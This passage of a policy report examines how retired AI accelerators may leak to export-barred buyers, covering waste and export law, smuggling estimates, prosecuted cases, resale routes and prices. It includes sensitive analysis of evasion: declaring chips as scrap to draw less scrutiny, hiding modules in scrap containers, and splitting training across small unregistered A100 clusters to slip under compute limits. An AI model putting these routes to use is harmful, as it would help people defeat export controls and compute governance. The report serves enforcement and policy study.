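2. The importing country agrees in writing before the shipment leaves. Transit countries may also need to agree.
3. A movement document travels with the waste from the start of the journey to the disposal site.

A shipment without this consent counts as illegal traffic. If the exporter is responsible, the exporting country must normally ensure that someone takes the waste back within 30 days.

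The United States never ratified the Basel Convention, and member countries may not trade controlled waste with a non-member unless they have a separate agreement. The US has one with the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, although each of them applies its own rules, according to OECD (2024). The US agreement with Malaysia allows imports of hazardous waste from Malaysia but not exports to it, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *New International Requirements for Electrical and Electronic Waste*. In *Basel Convention E-Amendments Set to Enter into Force on January 1, 2025*, the Recycled Materials Association warned US recyclers that the new controls would significantly restrict their export markets.

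US law is much looser. It requires notice and consent for exports of hazardous waste, cathode ray tubes and many types of batteries, but doesn't regulate exports of non-hazardous electronic waste. It also exempts scrap metal and shredded circuit boards that go to genuine recycling. A US company can therefore ship a container of shredded accelerators to Malaysia without breaking US waste law, even though importing it from the US is illegal in Malaysia, as Puckett told Resource Recycling.

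Congress has considered closing this gap. The Secure E-Waste Export and Recycling Act, introduced in 2019, would have banned most exports of untested used electronics. Its main purpose was to stop salvaged chips from returning as counterfeits in US military equipment. It exempted tested, working equipment, so it would have done little to control used accelerators. The House passed similar language in 2022 as part of a larger bill on competition with China, but the final law omitted it. In its 2025 report, the Basel Action Network again called for stronger US controls on scrap exports.

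### When scrap still needs an export license

Whether equipment is legally waste depends mainly on what will happen to it. A module going to a smelter is waste even if it still works, while one going to a new user normally isn't. A module going for repair may be waste in one country but not another, because each country applies its own definition, whatever the exporter writes on the invoice.

Export control depends on what the chip is, where it is going and who will use it. Calling an accelerator scrap doesn't change its classification, and a false description in an export filing is a separate violation. Minor damage probably doesn't change the classification either. The Commerce Department's technical notes base a chip's performance score on its theoretical peak, taken as the highest figure the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. By that method, an H100 with a burned-out power circuit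 still scores about 15,800, although it can't run until someone repairs it.

The Export Administration Regulations don't specify how damaged an accelerator must be before it stops being controlled. The closest guidance covers former military items, most of which become scrap only after they have been mangled, crushed or cut beyond restoration. If the Commerce Department applied the same test to accelerators, a failed module with an intact die would still need a license, but one with a broken die probably wouldn't. Exporters who want certainty can ask the department for a formal classification.

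Export rules can already make destruction a condition of a shipment. When a US company replaces defective equipment abroad under a license exception for servicing and replacement, it must ensure that the old item is destroyed or returned, either before the new one ships or promptly afterwards. The exception doesn't cover every item or destination.

The memory in an accelerator could need an export license after the processor is ruined. Since December 2024, the US has separately controlled high-bandwidth memory that transfers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter. An H100's memory stack transfers about 670 gigabytes a second and covers about 110 square millimeters, so it transfers roughly 6 gigabytes a second per square millimeter. The rule excludes memory packaged with a processor if the package is mainly for processing, but the exclusion would no longer cover an intact stack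 once a salvager removed it.

The next table applies these rules to an H100 going from the United States to a country for which it needs a license. The last two export entries are inferences from the weapons guidance.

| Condition and purpose | Basel Convention | US export control |
|---|---|---|
| Working, for reuse | Usually not waste | License needed |
| Failed, for repair | Depends on the country | License needed |
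| Failed, for smelting, with the die intact | Waste | License probably needed |
| Die broken, for smelting | Waste | Probably no license for the processor; surviving memory may need one |
| Shredded finely, for smelting | Waste, unless sorted into clean metal | Probably no license |

An exporter can keep a module out of waste law by showing that it works, but this also confirms that it is a usable chip subject to export controls. Calling it scrap attracts less attention from export investigators, and US waste law may not require any notice of the shipment. The officials most likely to open the container are then those at the destination, who are looking for waste and may not recognize an H100.

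The international tariff system has had a code for electronic waste, 8549, since 2022, but some waste is still shipped under codes 8471 and 8473, which also cover new computers and their parts, so customs codes don't identify all exported scrap.

### Whether accelerators travel as scrap

Neither the Basel Action Network studies described above nor the news reports of seizures identify an AI accelerator in a scrap shipment. The tracker study used monitors and printers. The 2025 study relied heavily on shipping records, which wouldn't list an accelerator if the exporter had declared the load as aluminum. Both studies covered periods before operators began retiring accelerators in large numbers, so the absence of accelerators from their findings is weak evidence about the next few years.

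AI accelerators would be easy to hide in a scrap container. By the network's figures, an average container from the ten brokers held about 17 tonnes of scrap worth about $100,000. Six used H100s would be worth more than that and, with their heat sinks, weigh about 12 kilograms, less than 0.1% of the load. Anyone who knew what they were would be unlikely to sell them at scrap prices, but could arrange for a buyer to remove them when the container arrived.

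Accelerators could also reach a buyer without anyone planning to smuggle them. Mohamed Tarek El-Fatatry, who runs a Malaysian recycling company, told Mongabay that syndicates abroad often sort electronic waste before shipping it, so that importers can choose containers of valuable parts such as motherboards. A module that a US contractor wrongly marked as dead could end up in one of those containers. A worker at the destination might test it and sell it for hundreds of times its scrap value.

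A data center operator could check for this with the network's method, by hiding trackers in a few dead modules before sending them for destruction. A tracker that kept transmitting after the date on the certificate would be strong evidence that the contractor hadn't shredded that module. Certified e-Stewards recyclers agreed in 2016 to let the network use trackers when checking their performance.

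## How many retired chips reach barred buyers

Nobody has counted the retired accelerators that reach barred buyers, meaning people or organizations that need a US export license and don't have one. Researchers have estimated only the total number of AI chips smuggled into China, new and used combined. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts that total at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Supervising the destruction of retired chips could make a real difference to export controls if many of the smuggled chips were retired ones, but if almost all were new, inspectors would achieve more by checking on new servers.

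### How Epoch AI made its estimate

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, from the chips that left legitimate supply chains and from the chips on sale in China.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI listed the allegations in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. To account for undiscovered smuggling, it assumed that authorities and journalists had found about 25% of the total, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly because investigators detect tax evasion and corporate fraud at similar rates. Dividing 282,000 by 25% gives 1.1 million, but Epoch AI also made large deductions for doubtful allegations. Its median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

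Epoch AI makes its largest deductions in the two largest cases. US prosecutors allege that Super Micro servers worth $2.5 billion went to a front company and that most of them went on to China. The indictment gives a specific figure for only $510 million worth of the servers that went on to China. Epoch AI counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts anywhere from none to all of the missing 50,000.

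For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it used 38 to 150 vendors selling 204 to 12,000 chips each, ranges it took mostly from the think tank CNAS. It then added an allowance for companies that import chips without using a vendor. This gave a median of about 700,000 chips. Epoch AI combined the two estimates by drawing thousands of random values from each and averaging them, with more weight on the first estimate.

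An earlier estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk, 452,000 H100-equivalents, is close to Epoch AI's. The two estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI used CNAS's method for counting vendors. Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

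The median estimate is that smuggled chips provide only about 3% of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's. Nvidia has called chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket," according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

Epoch AI doesn't separate new chips from used ones. A count of vendors' sales would include used chips, but a list of prosecutions would include them only if someone had brought a case. The vendor estimate is higher by 170,000, but the two ranges overlap so much that we can't infer anything about used chips from the difference.

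### New and used equipment in the known cases

The largest cases mostly involve new servers. In the Super Micro case, a company in Southeast Asia allegedly ordered the servers from the manufacturer, according to The Washington Times (2026). One of the three defendants has pleaded guilty, and Super Micro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty.

In a separate case, prosecutors allege that three people arranged to buy servers from a California manufacturer and send them to China through Thailand. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* identifies the manufacturer as probably Super Micro. Prosecutors in Taiwan allege that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips reached China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. The B300 went on sale in 2025, so these servers were very unlikely to be worn out.

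In October 2026 the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of the owner of EarthMade Computer, a California reseller, for alleged smuggling. The department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes the equipment as high-end servers. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that one order covered 27 restricted servers for about $7.6 million. The price of about $281,000 each suggests that they were new.

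The Janford case is the most likely of the US prosecutions to have involved retired chips. The US Department of Justice alleges that Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never dealt in real estate, exported 400 A100s, supplied by an Alabama electronics company, to China. According to Fortune (2025), the two shipments took place between October 2024 and January 2025, when the A100 model was more than four years old. The chips could have been used units or unsold stock. Authorities stopped two further shipments, which allegedly contained H100s and H200s.

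| Case | Equipment | New or retired |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers ordered from the maker | New |
| Megaspeed | Up to 50,000 missing chips from its imports | New when imported |
| Thailand route | Servers ordered from the maker | Probably new |
| Taiwan | 130 B300 servers | Almost certainly new |
| EarthMade | More than $300 million of servers | Probably new |
| Janford | 400 A100s | Unknown |

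Super Micro and Megaspeed account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list, or 89%. Three of the listed cases involved only A100s: Janford's 400, a Shenzhen merchant's 60 and a student's six. Epoch AI counts an A100 as 0.315 of an H100, so even if all 466 of these chips were retired, they would make up only 0.05% of the known smuggling. Some of the H100s in other cases could have been second-hand, but few operators had retired any by 2025.

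The models use a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that about 17% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were A100s. That would be 29,000 chips and about 6% of that year's smuggled computing power. CNAS assumed that about a third were A100s, or about 14% of the computing power in its estimate. Both figures include any A100s that were still new.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found more evidence of older models in Chinese records. It reported that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found that 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth $13.4 million in total, went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It considers both totals almost certainly too low.

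The buyers included a state-owned telecommunications institute that contracted for four A100s, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). Shanghai Maritime University put out a tender for two A800s, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026), Costello examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and found that the Chinese military was still acquiring A100s, A800s and H100s years after the controls began.

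None of these purchases proves that a chip was retired from a foreign data center. Nvidia could legally sell A100s to China until October 2022 and A800s until late 2023, so a Chinese institute could be buying a used chip that had been in the country all along. An H100 purchase is better evidence of smuggling, because the controls covered the H100 before Nvidia shipped it in quantity, but it doesn't show whether the chip was new or used.

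The most direct report of retired equipment reaching China is a 2025 article in the Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes, *China reportedly turning to second-hand Nvidia A100, H100 GPUs after H20 ban*. Anonymous industry sources told the newspaper that second-hand AI systems were arriving from overseas, including large volumes of retired high-end equipment. "Large volumes" could mean hundreds of chips or tens of thousands.

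Prosecutions probably understate how many used chips reach barred buyers. A large order from a manufacturer leaves invoices and export filings that investigators can follow. But an operator that has sold its old chips has little reason to ask where they went, and one that paid to have them shredded assumes they were destroyed. Nvidia acknowledges that it can't track second-hand sales, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China*.

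### Where nobody may be checking the buyer

A retired chip can reach a barred buyer through a legal sale followed by an illegal export, or through theft. The table gives the closest known case for each route.

| Route | Closest known case | Did it involve retired accelerators? |
|---|---|---|
| Sale by a broker | Janford's 400 A100s | Unknown |
| Online sale or auction | Listings of restricted chips on Chinese marketplaces | Unknown |
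| Resale by a disposition contractor | None for accelerators | No known case |
| Sale of parts | Chinese repair shops that salvage chips from dead boards | Yes, but the boards may have failed in China |
| False report of destruction | None for accelerators; Apple's phones are the closest | No known case |

Brokers serve barred buyers outside China too. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Shenzhen vendor of B300s told a newspaper he also sells to Russians and Iranians. Thousands of B300s reportedly went up for sale in November 2026, and another seller, GPU Mart, attributed the surge to a new US rule on remote access to chips. If an operator sold working B300s because it could no longer rent them to its customers, those chips would have been retired after about a year in service.

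CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Among listings that gave a quantity, server listings averaged around 1,200 GPUs and card listings 400. CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable. If the quantities were real, they would suggest the chips were new, because few operators had 1,200 old H100s to sell by December 2024. The A100 cluster on eBay shows that retired chips are also sold openly in the United States, but nobody has reported who bought it.

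GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) documents the parts trade through visits to independent repair shops in China that salvage valuable chips from the dead boards of restricted GPUs. The shops could presumably do the same with a module from a US scrap container, though GamersNexus doesn't trace any boards to such a container.

Contractor resale may be the most important route despite the lack of cases. Operators normally dispose of working equipment this way, and a contractor that sells to a US trader has done nothing wrong even if the trader's customer later exports the chip illegally. An investigator might trace the exporter without learning that the chip came from a retired server.

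Exporting used chips to intermediaries in Southeast Asia has become harder. According to EconoTimes, the Commerce Department announced in November 2026 that it would require a license to ship advanced chips to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand), except when the buyer has its headquarters in the US. A US contractor would therefore need a license to send a used A100 to a Malaysian trader. Sales within the United States are unaffected.

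### What an older chip is worth to a barred buyer

The A100 is far slower than current accelerators but has as much memory as the standard H100. The B300 figures below are for one GPU, and its power use depends on the version. The B300 memory figure comes from Pan, Mo and Chen's reporting for Reuters.

| | A100 80GB | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion 16-bit operations a second | 312 | 990 | About 2,250 |
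| Computing power relative to an H100 | 0.32 | 1 | About 2.3 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Maximum power | 400 W | 700 W | 1,100 to 1,400 W |

A buyer would need about 3,200 A100s to match 1,000 H100s, and they would use about 1.8 times as much electricity. The B300's advantage is larger for software that can use less precise numbers. Pan and colleagues report that the B300 performs 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, about seven times the H100's rate at 8 bits.

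An A100 is more competitive for inference (running a finished AI model) than for training a new one. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* reports that companies in China rebuild A100s and H100s into inference systems. Developers can keep using Nvidia's established software, and an A100 can move 2 terabytes a second to and from its memory. According to the article, even a reused A100 is more attractive than the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with US rules. This is true for computing power, where the A100 is about twice as fast, but the H20 has more memory and twice the memory bandwidth, which often matters more for generating text.

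Prices in China suggest that buyers value A100s highly. An A100 server cost about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 and as much as 600,000 yuan by June 2026, according to the Financial Times, cited in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. The price of a B300 system doubled in six months to more than 8 million yuan. At the later prices, and assuming eight accelerators per machine, the A100 server cost about 240,000 yuan per H100-equivalent and the B300 system about 440,000. A buyer who could not afford the newest hardware could therefore get the same computing power for a little over half the price, though with higher electricity bills.

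The price gap probably widened later in the year. By November, sellers in China were asking up to $3.4 million for a B300 server, five to six times the US price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026).

Rising A100 prices also suggest that too few retired chips were entering China to meet demand, since a plentiful supply of used A100s would have limited the increase. Traders had lost other sources because of arrests and investigations in the United States, Taiwan and Malaysia, and Chinese customs were blocking H200s that the US had approved for export. But the higher price, 75,000 yuan per chip including a share of the server, gives traders far more reason to look for retired A100s than they had a year earlier.

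Even a broken A100 can be worth buying. One Chinese repair company charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan per GPU, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025), which is much less than a working A100's share of the June 2026 server price. Another firm repairs up to 200 AI chips a month, according to Techzine's *Illegal Nvidia chips repaired en masse in China*. Industry sources told BNN Bloomberg that a GPU usually runs for two to five years before it needs repair, and some of China's A100s and H100s have been running around the clock for years, so demand for spare parts and replacements should grow. A module that a US operator scraps as dead may be repairable, but at a price the operator considers too high.

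### Using old chips to hide a training run

Older chips could also help a developer avoid domestic rules or a future treaty. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, from May 2026, argues that a developer could secretly exceed a legal limit on training by adding old, unregistered hardware to new, registered hardware. Recent methods let different chip models work on the same training run while exchanging relatively little data. A developer with 1,000 registered H100s could gain up to 32% more computing power by adding 1,000 unregistered A100s.

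The paper simulates a more extreme case in which every chip is in a small cluster below the draft treaty's registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The clusters communicate over ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits a second. In about two years, 625 simulated sites with 50 A100s each could match the effective computing Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B, its largest model of 2024. The hardware would cost about $441 million.

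The A100 is well suited to illegal training split across several sites because the draft treaty limits computing power but not memory. Fifty A100s have about the same computing power as 16 H100s but 4,000 gigabytes of memory instead of 1,280, so each site can hold a larger model and depends less on the others. The paper recommends also requiring registration for any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, a threshold that seventeen 80GB A100s would exceed. It estimates that a large illegal training run would then cost about 50% more and need roughly five times as many sites.

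The 31,250 A100s in the simulation amount to about 3% of a million retired chips, so even a modest leak could supply them. But 625 secret sites would need many staff, any of whom might report the operation. The largest published training run using these methods was about 80 times smaller than the simulated one. By the paper's estimate, the distributed system would be only 15% as efficient as a single data center. It would also produce a weaker model than the same computing power could if used optimally.

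A Chinese company using smuggled chips would probably not need to spread them out, since selling restricted chips is legal in China. At the simulation's assumed speed, the same 31,250 A100s could do the job in one data center in under four months. The paper's argument for registering old chips is therefore more relevant to a treaty that includes China, or to rules on domestic developers, than to current export controls.

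### If a million accelerators were retired in a year

This illustration compares possible leaks with Epoch AI's estimate. Here, a leaked chip is a retired chip that reaches a barred buyer by any route, including a legal sale followed by an illegal export.

| Leak rate | Chips leaked | H100-equivalents if all were A100s | H100-equivalents if all were H100s | Share of Epoch AI's 660,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
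| 1% | 10,000 | 3,150 | 10,000 | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 15,750 | 50,000 | 2.4% to 7.6% |
| 20% | 200,000 | 63,000 | 200,000 | 9.5% to 30% |

Only the conversion rate of 0.315 and the 660,000 come from Epoch AI. The other inputs are assumptions:

- One million retirements is a round number, not a forecast or a count.
- Nobody has measured the leak rate for accelerators. The 20% rate is close to the 18% of devices that Apple said had returned to use after it sent them for destruction, but Apple's figure is for one contractor and a product that is much easier to sell.
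- A real batch would contain several chip models, so the A100 and H100 columns are two simple cases.
- The calculation assumes that every leaked chip works or that the buyer can repair it.

Even the largest result, 200,000 H100-equivalents, is below Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the retired chips were all A100s, about 92% of the million would have to leak for the total to reach 290,000.

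However, Epoch AI's total covers two years of smuggling, while the illustration covers one year of retirements. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 alone is 480,000. A 20% leak would equal 13% of that figure for A100s and 42% for H100s. A 5% leak would equal about 3% for A100s and 10% for H100s. Leaked A100s would therefore be a minor source of computing power for barred buyers at any plausible rate, but a high leak rate for H100s would be serious.

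Retirements could soon far exceed a million. About 800,000 of Google's TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI, though a barred buyer would find a TPU much harder to use than an Nvidia GPU. De Vries-Gao's waste forecast implies 8 to 14 million retired accelerators a year by 2030. If 5% of them reached barred buyers and each matched an H100, those buyers would gain 400,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents a year, about as many as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

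Those chips would be a smaller share of the world's computing power by then. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued for five years, the computing power sold each quarter would grow almost a hundredfold. 700,000 H100-equivalents would then matter much less to a company competing with the leading AI developers, but they could still be enough for a military or a surveillance agency that wanted to run existing models.
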